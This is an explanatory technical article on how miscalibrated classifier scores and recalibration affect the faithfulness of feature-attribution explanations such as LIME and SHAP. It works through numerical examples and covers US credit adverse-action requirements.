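# Faithfulness of explanations for classifier decisions when the scores are miscalibrated

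## Scores, calibration and explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes fixed in advance, such as spam or not spam, tumour or no tumour. Along with its decision it usually returns a score, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability. Many systems add an explanation, such as a few highlighted words or a sentence giving a reason. The score is calibrated if it behaves like a probability, and the explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the score. Researchers have mostly studied calibration and faithfulness separately. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, still described the role of calibration in explanation methods as largely unexplored.

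Suppose a platform's classifier flags a post as harassment, gives it a score of 0.95 and highlights the words "idiot" and "pathetic" as the explanation. A moderator can ask whether the post is in fact harassment, whether about 95% of posts scored 0.95 are harassment, and whether those two words produced the score or something else did, such as the account name. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others. The classifier may be right about this post even though its scores generally run too high. It may also be wrong about this post even though its scores are well calibrated, since about five in every hundred posts scored 0.95 should then be false alarms. In either case, the highlighted words may or may not have produced the score.

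### Calibration and its measurement

Nothing about one post can show whether 0.95 was the correct number for it, because the post is harassment or it isn't. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, asks what then separates a prediction of 0.6 from one of 0.9, and finds the difference in groups: of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6 about 60 should occur, and of 100 with 0.9 about 90. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

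P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the class the classifier picks, Y is the true class and P̂ is the score of the picked class. Among all decisions with score p, in other words, a share p is right.

Calibration is a property of a classifier over many cases. Decker and colleagues use the example of an image classifier that detects a bee with 99% confidence. That figure is reliable only if 99% of the predictions at that confidence level are correct, which can't be determined from one photograph. If a moderation classifier is calibrated, about 95 of its next hundred flags at 0.95 should be correct, but the scores can't be used to identify the wrong ones.

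The definition above covers only the score of the winning class, which is a limitation when there are more than two classes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes two models that give "no creature" the same top score for the same image, but split the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". The definition does not distinguish these outputs, though a self-driving car might need to act differently on them. A stricter version, class-wise calibration, applies the same requirement to the score of each class separately.

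No real classifier meets the definition exactly, and a finite sample could not confirm it anyway, since few decisions share precisely the same score. The usual remedy is to sort decisions into bins of similar score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

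where |Bₘ| is the number of decisions in bin m, n is the total, acc is the share of right decisions and conf is the average score.

Suppose a classifier makes 200 decisions, giving 100 of them a score of 0.9 and the other 100 a score of 0.6. It gets 70 right in the first group and 60 right in the second. The gap between accuracy and score is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20 in the 0.9 bin and |0.60 − 0.60| = 0 in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the decisions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

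The 0.10 doesn't match the calibration error of either group. All of the error comes from the decisions scored 0.9, which a platform would be most tempted to act on without review. The formula takes absolute values, so it would also give 0.10 if the scores were too low by the same amount.

ECE also depends on how the scores are binned, so a published ECE means little unless the binning is reported too. Suppose 80 of the decisions scored 0.6 had been right instead of 60. With separate bins, both gaps are 0.20, and so is the ECE. With all 200 decisions in one bin, the overconfident half cancels the underconfident half. The average score and the accuracy are then both 0.75, and the ECE is zero. Using more bins can instead inflate the ECE, because each bin holds only a few cases. Pavlovic gives a toy example of nine predictions whose ECE is 0.104 with five bins; with ten bins, it would be about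 0.18.

### Calibrated scores that carry no information

Suppose 30% of the posts in a moderation queue are harassment, and a classifier gives every post a harassment score of 0.3. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the posts scored 0.3 are harassment, but it is useless for choosing which posts to remove, because every post has the same score. More generally, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor that always returns the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is the best predictor that the inputs allow, so calibration alone cannot distinguish the two.

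*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on two-class problems with tabular data, including one that ignored its input and returned the class frequencies. That classifier had the best average rank on an ECE-type measure but ranked near the bottom on log loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the true class a low probability. The problem is worse in small samples. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the base rate gets an error as low as or lower than reporting the true probability of each case, on ECE and on every other calibration measure known before that work. This happens because chance variation averages out over the whole sample when all cases share one score, but remains within the small groups formed when scores spread over many values.

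A slightly miscalibrated score can be far more useful for decisions than a perfectly calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always forecasts a 50% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. The other correctly forecasts 0% or 100% on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining days forecasts 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. For any decision based on the forecast, acting on the miscalibrated forecaster never gives a lower expected payoff than acting on the calibrated one, and often gives a higher one.

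A classifier can also be calibrated over a whole population but miscalibrated for part of it. Suppose 1,000 posts are scored 0.9, of which 900 are in English and 100 are in another language. If 846 of the English posts and 54 of the others are harassment, the total is 900 out of 1,000, which matches the score. But a calibrated score for the smaller group would be 0.54. Gopalan and Hu give a medical example, a risk model that is calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for those with a certain history. They describe a stronger requirement called multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups at once.

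Two calibrated predictors can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain without contradiction, because each groups that day with a different set of days. So there is no single correct score for an explanation to account for, and explanations of the two scores could both be faithful, each to its own model.

### Recalibration

Engineers can often repair miscalibrated scores without retraining the classifier, by using held-out labelled cases to fit a small correction to the logit, the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability. Platt scaling replaces the score of a two-class classifier with σ(az + b), where z is the logit, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and a and b are fitted. Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, and divides all logits by it. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of 2.94; with T = 2, the logit falls to 1.47 and the score to 0.81. Dividing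 by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same. Platt's offset b can change the predicted class. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.48. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class.

Temperature scaling became well known through its results on the image networks of the 2010s. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a benchmark with 100 classes. Those networks are now outdated, but miscalibration is still a problem. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are fairly well calibrated after their first phase of training, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both put that calibration at risk. Corrections do not always help.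 In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, Platt scaling improved log loss in 49.8% of cases. A correction also holds only for data like those used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier findings that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when the data shift.

### Kinds of explanation

The most studied explanations are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the score. Many methods get these numbers by removing parts of the input and watching the score. Suppose someone deletes the two insults from the flagged post, singly and together, and records what the classifier returns:

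| Insults left in the post | Score |
|---|---|
| "idiot" and "pathetic" | 0.95 |
| "pathetic" only | 0.90 |
| "idiot" only | 0.85 |
| neither | 0.15 |

Leave-one-out attribution removes each word in turn from the full post and measures the drop in the score, which is 0.05 for "idiot" and 0.10 for "pathetic". Both words look minor because the remaining insult keeps the score nearly as high, but the score falls sharply when both are removed.

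Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's effect over every combination of the other words. "Idiot" adds 0.70 when it appears alone and 0.05 when "pathetic" is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.375. For "pathetic" the effects are 0.75 and 0.10, and the average is 0.425. The two values add up to 0.80, the full difference between 0.15 and 0.95. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used method SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that SHAP divides up the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Measuring the same deletions in logits instead of probabilities would give different numbers.

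*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple model around it. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and collects the classifier's score for each. It then fits a linear formula to those scores, using only a few words and counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

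Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they summarise the changes. Each of these choices can distort the explanation. For example, deleting a word leaves a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to it erratically.

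An extracted highlight is simpler to read than an attribution because it marks some of the words without attaching numbers to them. Developers can derive one by keeping the top few words of an attribution, or they can ask a language model to name the words that mattered. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) give the example of a film review, "The movie was boring but visually ok", which a model labels negative while highlighting "boring". Both kinds of highlight look the same on the screen, but only the attribution involves measuring the score, while a model that names its own important words is generating more text.

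The same goes for a written rationale, a free-text reason given with a decision. In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model predicts whether a customer will buy a product that a review calls expensive but of high quality and very useful. The rationale is that "expensive" counts against a purchase, but the positive points outweigh it. A person might well reason that way, but we can't tell from the text whether the model's prediction depended on any such weighing.

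### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, as most later work does. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. A separate text generator trained on human-written reasons and attached to a classifier will probably produce plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. LIME's explanation that "Posting" signals atheism is implausible as a reason, but it appears to describe a bad classifier accurately.

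They conclude from this that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and should not be used to judge faithfulness. A rater who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. The two insults show one way an explanation can fall short. Heat maps, which colour each word by its importance, assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, but "idiot" and "pathetic" don't. A single number per word cannot show that either insult alone is nearly enough.

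*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) distinguishes two requirements for attributions on numerical data. An attribution should have the right sign, so that a feature with a positive attribution raises the score, and it should have the right size. For some models, no single sign is correct across the whole range of a feature. In the paper's example, an anomaly detector's score rises as a measurement moves away from zero in either direction. Moving the measurement from −0.5 to 0 lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.50, and moving it on to 1 raises the score to 0.73. The attribution can therefore be faithful only near the input being explained.

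They also warn against equating faithfulness with a good fit. Suppose a credit classifier gives low scores to members of an ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes in the data. A simple model that uses only income may reproduce the classifier's scores closely, but the explanation drawn from it will leave out ethnicity, which is what an auditor would most want to know about.

### The four combinations

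Good calibration is no evidence that explanations of a classifier's decisions are faithful, or vice versa, because the two tests measure different things. A calibration test compares scores with the true labels of many decisions and needs no access to the classifier's workings. A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the classifier itself, so the tester must be able to change the input and watch the score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a faithfulness test should not use labels at all, because an explanation ought to be as faithful to a wrong decision as to a right one.

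Readers can misinterpret even a faithful explanation of a calibrated score. The newsgroup classifier could have been calibrated on its held-out messages, since "Posting" was associated with atheism there too. A reader who took the word as a sign of anyone's beliefs would be confusing a reason for the score with a reason for the fact being predicted, and the scores would probably be unreliable on messages from elsewhere. For the classifier that gives every post 0.3, the only faithful attribution is zero for every word, because the score never changes. A moderator could easily mistake those zeros for a fault in the explanation method.

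Suppose that only 70% of posts with a score of 0.95 turn out to be harassment. The Shapley values computed above are still correct, because the two insults did raise the score from 0.15 to 0.95. But they are shares of an inflated score, so a moderator who treats them as a measure of evidence will think the case against the post is stronger than it is. An explanation of an overconfident score can therefore be faithful to the model and still mislead a moderator about the post. Detecting the problem requires comparing scores with labels, because the explanation itself contains no error. Scores that are too low make good evidence look weak.

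An unfaithful explanation of a calibrated score causes harm when somebody acts on the reason it gives. It does not change the error rate, so a platform that removes every post scored 0.95 will still get the one false alarm in twenty that it expects. But if the explanation blames two insults when the account name drove the score, a user who deletes both insults and posts again will be flagged again. Likewise, an auditor who relies on such an explanation will wrongly clear the credit classifier of bias. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation beside it. Because that belief has legal consequences, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

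A fluent but unfaithful explanation can make a miscalibrated score of 0.95 seem justified, and the high score can make the explanation seem well founded, even though neither has been checked. Such an explanation could still help users make better decisions, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust decisions with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task. The highlights would work as a crude confidence signal, perhaps a better one than the score, but they would misrepresent the model's reasoning in every case.

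## How the scale of a score changes its explanation

Deleting "idiot" from the flagged post lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90. That is a drop of 0.05 in probability, but about 0.75 in logits. A fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is also 0.05 in probability, but only 0.20 in logits. Attribution methods measure such drops, so their results depend on whether an engineer applies them to the logit, the probability or the final yes or no. Recalibration changes how these outputs relate to each other. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, and it leaves some explanations unchanged, but not all.

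### Additive logits

The simplest case is a classifier whose logit is a sum, z = b + c₁ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the contribution of feature i and becomes zero when someone removes the feature. Removing feature i lowers the logit by cᵢ whatever else is present, so leave-one-out attributions and Shapley values both equal cᵢ. Temperature scaling replaces z with

z/T = b/T + c₁/T + … + cₙ/T.

Every attribution shrinks by the same factor, and the order and the ratios stay as they were.

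When the score is a probability, removing feature i lowers it by σ(z/T) − σ((z − cᵢ)/T), and the size of this drop depends on where z lies on the logistic curve. If feature A contributes 3, feature B contributes 1 and the baseline b is 0, the logit is 4. With T = 1, the score is 0.982, and removing A lowers it by 0.251, while removing B lowers it by 0.029. With T = 2, the score falls to 0.881, but the drops grow to 0.258 for A and 0.063 for B.

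After recalibration, the classifier is less confident, but both features appear to matter more. At T = 1, removing B moves the logit from 4 to 3, where the sigmoid curve is nearly flat. At T = 2, the same removal moves it from 2 to 1.5, where the curve is steeper. Removing A lowers the probability 8.5 times as much as removing B before recalibration and 4.1 times as much afterwards. As T grows, this ratio approaches 3, the ratio of the two features' contributions to the logit. An auditor who compared the two sets of probabilities might conclude that the recalibrated classifier relies more on B, although its weights have not changed.

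### Rankings under a change of scale

The leave-one-out order of A and B did not change in that example, and for two classes it never does. Write v(S) for the logit when only the features in S are present, N for the full set of features, and g for any strictly increasing function, such as the conversion to probabilities at some temperature. On the new scale, removing feature i lowers the output by

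g(v(N)) − g(v(N without i)).

The first term is the same for every feature, so the largest drop belongs to the feature whose removal leaves the lowest output. An increasing function cannot change which output is lowest.

The proof holds for signed drops in the score but fails when features are ranked by absolute effect. Suppose a post has a logit of 2, deleting an insult lowers it to 0, and deleting an apology raises it to 4.5. The apology has the larger effect in logits (2.5 against 2), but the insult has the larger effect in probabilities (0.38 against 0.11).

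With more than two classes, even the signed order can change, because each score depends on several logits. Suppose the winning class has a logit of 6 and the other two classes have logits of 0. Deleting A raises one of the other logits to 5, and deleting B raises both to 4. At T = 1, the winning class's score drops by 0.265 without A and by 0.208 without B, so A ranks first. At T = 2, the drops are 0.306 and 0.333, so B ranks first. The classifier picks the same class in every case.

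Changing the temperature can change the order of features' Shapley values, even with only two classes. A Shapley value averages a feature's effects, which can fall on steep or flat parts of the sigmoid curve. The temperature changes how much each effect contributes to that average.

Consider a post with three words. A is a mild insult, B is harmless alone but threatening next to C, and the logits include v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0, v(AC) = 3 and v(BC) = 5. With three features, the Shapley value of A is

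φ(A) = ⅓[v(A) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(AB) − v(B)] + ⅙[v(AC) − v(C)] + ⅓[v(ABC) − v(BC)],

where ∅ is the post with all three words removed. Swapping A and B gives φ(B). When we subtract one from the other, v(∅), v(C), v(AB) and v(ABC) cancel, which leaves

φ(A) − φ(B) = ½{[v(A) − v(B)] + [v(AC) − v(BC)]}.

In logits, A's attribution minus B's is ½(1 − 2) = −0.5, so B ranks above A. For probabilities, we first divide the four logits by the temperature T and apply the sigmoid. At T = 1 the difference is ½[(0.731 − 0.500) + (0.953 − 0.993)], or about +0.095, so A ranks above B. At T = 4 it is ½[(0.562 − 0.500) + (0.679 − 0.777)], or about −0.018, so B ranks above A again. The order switches near T = 2.2. In logits, B's advantage when C is present is larger than A's advantage when C is absent, but at T = 1 it falls where the sigmoid is almost flat and shrinks to 0.040.

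The remaining logits do not affect this comparison, but the full Shapley values depend on them. Let v(∅) = v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 1 and v(ABC) = 6, and suppose the classifier flags a post when the score is above 0.5. Flagging a post counts as 1 and not flagging it counts as 0.

| Output explained | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, T = 1 | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Logit, T = 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
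| Probability, T = 1 | 0.192 | 0.097 | 0.208 |
| Probability, T = 4 | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.151 |
| Decision, any T | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Word A ranks last by its effect on the logit but first by its effect on the decision, because A alone is enough to get the post flagged, while B and C are enough only together. If the platform highlights the two words with the largest effect on the probability, the moderator sees A and C highlighted before recalibration and B and C after it, even though the post is flagged both times.

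The score falls from 0.998 to 0.818, but the decision stays the same because the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of zero at any temperature. A platform that removes only posts scoring above 0.9 would have to lower its threshold to about 0.63 to keep removing the same posts.

Reversals like this require an interaction between features. The Shapley value of A minus that of B is a positively weighted sum of v(S with A) − v(S with B) over all subsets S of the other features. If adding A gives a higher score than adding B for every S, no increasing rescaling of the score can rank B above A. Additive logits always meet this condition because the difference between adding A and adding B is the same for every S. Classifiers with only two features also meet it because the empty set is the only S. The example doesn't meet it, since A gives a higher score than B when added alone but a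 lower one when added to C.

### Formal definitions of faithfulness

If changing the temperature can reorder the features in an explanation, we need a way to tell which order is faithful. Potyka and colleagues give testable definitions of faithfulness for classifiers that are smooth functions of continuous features. Let C(x) be the score of a class at input x, and sᵢ the attribution of feature i.

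An attribution method is locally qualitatively faithful if, for every input, there is a distance ε within which the signs of the attributions are right. If feature i has a positive attribution sᵢ, raising that feature alone by less than ε must raise the score, and lowering it must lower the score. If sᵢ is negative, the reverse must hold. Global faithfulness requires this at every distance. These conditions don't restrict features with zero attribution, so a method that gives every feature zero satisfies them. A stronger version also requires that a feature with zero attribution have no effect on the score nearby.

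Local quantitative faithfulness concerns size. For a small change h in the input, it requires

C(x + h) = C(x) + Σ hᵢsᵢ + e(h),

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h, so that e(h)/‖h‖ goes to 0. Potyka and colleagues prove that exactly one attribution meets this requirement, the gradient, which lists the slope of the score with respect to each feature.

If a and b in the additive example vary continuously between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), the score is σ((3a + b)/T). At a = b = 1 the gradient is (3, 1) multiplied by p(1 − p)/T, where p is the score. This gives 0.053 and 0.018 at T = 1, and 0.157 and 0.052 at T = 2. The gradient, the leave-one-out drops and the logit contributions all have the right signs, so all are qualitatively faithful. Only the gradient is quantitatively faithful to the probability, but the logit contributions, 3 and 1, describe the logit exactly. A claim that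 an attribution is quantitatively faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output and, for probabilities, the temperature.

For two classes, temperature also doesn't change how the gradient ranks features. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(z/T) is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p)/T, which is the same positive number for every feature. We can extend the three-word example to continuous values by letting the logit vary linearly in each word while the others stay fixed. The gradient at the full post is then in the proportions 1, 3 and 5 for A, B and C, at any temperature and on both the logit and probability scales. This ranking matches the leave-one-out order but differs from that of the Shapley values of the probability at T = 1.

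That argument for gradients is weaker than it may seem, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a moderator thinks about whole words. At T = 1 the three slopes add up to about 0.02, but deleting all three words lowers the score by 0.498. Words are also either present or absent, whereas Potyka and colleagues recommend gradients only for continuous data.

They also ran an experiment with logistic regression, in which the weights show how the classifier treats each feature. They measured how closely each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking of the weights on three data sets, about banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes. The rank correlations were between 0.976 and 1.000 for LIME, and −0.073, 0.272 and 0.166 for SHAP. They take this as evidence that SHAP can give unfaithful explanations, but we should expect low correlations even from exact Shapley values.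 SHAP describes how a case differs from a typical one, while LIME and the gradient describe what would happen if a feature changed. For an additive logit, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, so a feature with a large weight should get an attribution of zero when its value is average.

### Averaging before or after the conversion

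In the examples above, removing a feature left a single logit. Many methods instead replace the missing feature with a range of values from the data and average the model's outputs. The result then depends on whether they average logits or probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) illustrates the difference with a logit that is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average logit is 2. The average probability is (0.500 + 0.982)/2 = 0.741, which corresponds to a logit of 1.05.

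Leave-one-out order normally survives rescaling, but averaging over replacement values can break this rule. Suppose removing A leaves a logit of 0 with one replacement value and 4 with another, while removing B always leaves 1.5. The average logit is lower after removing B, so B ranks first. If we average probabilities at temperature T = 1 instead, removing A leaves 0.741 and removing B leaves 0.818, so A ranks first. At T = 4 the averages are 0.616 and 0.593, and B ranks first again. The order can change this way even when features don't interact, as long as a feature's replacement values give different logits.

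Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the choice of scale changes a Shapley explanation in an additive logit model with two independent, normally distributed features. They compared Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the yes/no decision on a million simulated cases. When the two features' contributions had standard deviations of 2 and 1 and the log-odds averaged zero, the log-odds and probability explanations differed on the sign of an attribution in 6.45% of cases and on the most important feature in 3.53%. With average log-odds of 1, these figures rose to 10.71% and 5.53%. The log-odds and decision explanations differed more often, on the sign in 23.94% of cases and on the most important feature in 10.77%.

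Attributions can differ in sign between log-odds and probabilities, even though the two rise and fall together, because learning a feature's value also narrows the range of possible scores. Above 0.5 the logistic curve bends downwards, so a wide spread of logits has a lower average probability than a narrow spread around the same centre. When the average log-odds are positive, a feature at its average therefore gets zero attribution in log-odds but a positive attribution in probabilities. A feature slightly below its average can get a negative attribution in log-odds and a positive one in probabilities.

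The spread also affects which feature ranks first. Kumar and Chandran imagine a bank that accepts applicants with log-odds above zero. Two features each add 0.1 to the log-odds, but the first varies widely among applicants and the second hardly varies. If the bank knows only the first value, it can be nearly sure of the outcome, because the second is unlikely to reverse it. If it knows only the second, it learns very little about the outcome. The first feature therefore matters more to the decision, even though both contribute equally to the log-odds.

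When Kumar and Chandran reduced the standard deviations to 0.02 and 0.01, the log-odds and probability explanations almost always agreed, because the logistic curve is almost straight over such a short range. They disagreed about the sign in 0.00% of cases when the average log-odds was zero and in 0.23% when it was 1. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, they disagreed about the sign in 21.34% of cases. The probability explanations then nearly matched those for the decision, because almost every score was close to 0 or 1. When the average log-odds is zero, dividing the logits by 100 reduces these standard deviations to 2 and 1, and dividing by 100 again reduces them to 0.02 and 0.01. The three settings can therefore be read as one classifier at three temperatures. Correcting an overconfident classifier should bring its probability explanations closer to its log-odds explanations, at least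 in a model this simple.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that the user acts on, such as the decision when approving loans and the probability when estimating default rates. This is sensible, but they also note that the values in a decision explanation jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

Similar reorderings occur in more complex models. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show summary plots over many cases, with the features ordered differently for log-odds than for probabilities. They obtained the probability attributions by rescaling the log-odds ones. For one case and one baseline, this multiplies every feature's attribution by the same factor, so it can't change their order. But the factor differs between pairs of case and baseline,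 so averaging over many pairs can change the order.

### Reasons for refusing credit

These choices have the clearest consequences in credit scoring, because lenders in the United States have a legal duty to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* reproduces the regulation's text.

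The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, is *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

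This comes close to legally requiring faithfulness. It applies to the score as the lender computed it, and the comment does not require that score to be calibrated. A lender whose scores exaggerate the risk of default can comply by accurately reporting what produced them.

Under the comment, a lender can select as reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either among applicants at or slightly above the passing score or among all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard, where the logit is a sum. For such a scorecard, each factor's shortfall is its Shapley value in log-odds relative to the chosen group, and temperature scaling cannot reorder the reasons as long as the group stays the same. A model built from many decision trees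 has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to choose an attribution method, a scale and a way of filling in missing features, and the comment does not address those choices.

Sudjianto and Burakov studied such a model on simulated credit records. They grouped related fields into six blocks, such as late payments and revolving credit (mostly card debt), and explained each refusal by the gap in log-odds between the applicant and 50 others who had narrowly passed. They proved that recalibrating the raw logit m to a + bm, with b positive, multiplies every block's attribution by b and keeps the leading reason the same, as long as the comparison applicants don't change. But recalibration can change the comparison group, and therefore the reasons, because they defined "narrowly passed" as within 0.3 of the cutoff in recalibrated log-odds. If recalibration halves the logits, that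 band covers 0.6 on the old scale and takes in safer applicants than before.

The choice of comparison group strongly affected the explanations. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced randomly chosen applicants from the band with those most similar to the refused applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. Imperfect fitting of the model had much less effect. With the comparison group fixed, the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of applicants. Miscalibration did not cause the changes, since the model's ECE was at most 0.005.

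One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The score gap between this applicant and the randomly chosen group was 1.76. Late payments contributed 1.87 to the gap, while revolving credit contributed −0.07 because that group also used 53% of its credit on average. Everyone in the more similar group also had a late payment, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with this group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant as an extreme case. Still, both groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed, and a lender could honestly report either reason as the main one.

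Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicts death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex were prominent in the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more.

Sudjianto and Burakov's paper is mainly about a different quantity, conditional weight of evidence, which measures how much a block of information changes the estimated odds of default once the rest of the record is known. Suppose an applicant's estimated probability of default is 10% given the rest of the record, and 20% when the lender also looks at revolving credit. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is log 2.25 = 0.81. The 10% is an average of probabilities over the revolving credit profiles that occur among applicants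 with the same remaining record, and it is converted to log-odds only after the averaging.

Averaged over all orders in which the lender might learn the blocks, these amounts add up to the total evidence in the record. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that Shapley values computed from a model equal this allocation under three conditions: the model's scores are the true probabilities, missing features follow their actual distribution given the known ones, and the model's outputs are averaged as probabilities. Averaging them as log-odds generally gives a different answer. A calibrated model may still fail the first condition, because calibration only requires scores to be right on average across applicants with the same score, while the condition requires them to be right for every record.

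Even when all the conditions hold, the result may be unsuitable as a reason for refusal. Sundjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from their simulated risk formula, so it no longer directly affected default. The average evidence assigned to it among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because instalment debt was still correlated with other signs of financial stress. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, by Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), gives a starker example, in which a function returns y² and ignores x, but the two features take rare values together. Shapley values that fill in missing features from the data assign 11.25 to each feature. A lender using this method could tell applicants that they were refused because of a factor the model did not use, which the official interpretation forbids. Replacing features with the values of actual comparison applicants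 avoids the problem, because changing an unused feature cannot change the output.

In a 2023 circular, the CFPB gave more specific guidance on complex models, telling lenders that they could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the checklist did not accurately identify the principal reasons for a decision. The agency withdrew this circular and a 2022 circular on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in force. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, an April 2026 rule amended the regulation, but the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they have no official instruction on which scale to use when computing them.

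## Tests that remove or plant input features

Most tests of faithfulness remove the parts of the input that an explanation names, run the classifier again and measure the change in the score. For example, if a lender names late payments as the main reason for a refusal, an auditor can remove them from the record. If late payments drove the score, it should change a great deal.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

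DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets in which people marked the evidence for each label, defined two measures that later work uses widely:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here r is the set of highlighted words, and p is the score of the class predicted for the full text x. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the score falls without those words, and sufficiency near zero, because the words alone keep the score up. Either number can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the highlighted words raises the score.

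For the flagged post, removing "idiot" and "pathetic" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15, so a highlight of both words has a comprehensiveness of 0.80. A highlight of "idiot" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.05. If the classifier gives 0.93 to a text containing only the two insults, the sufficiency of the pair is 0.02. Some later papers subtract the sufficiency drop from 1 so that higher values are better, and readers have to check which version a paper uses.

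A feature attribution ranks all the words instead of selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the drops. They do the same with a random order as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's ranking had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for the random order.

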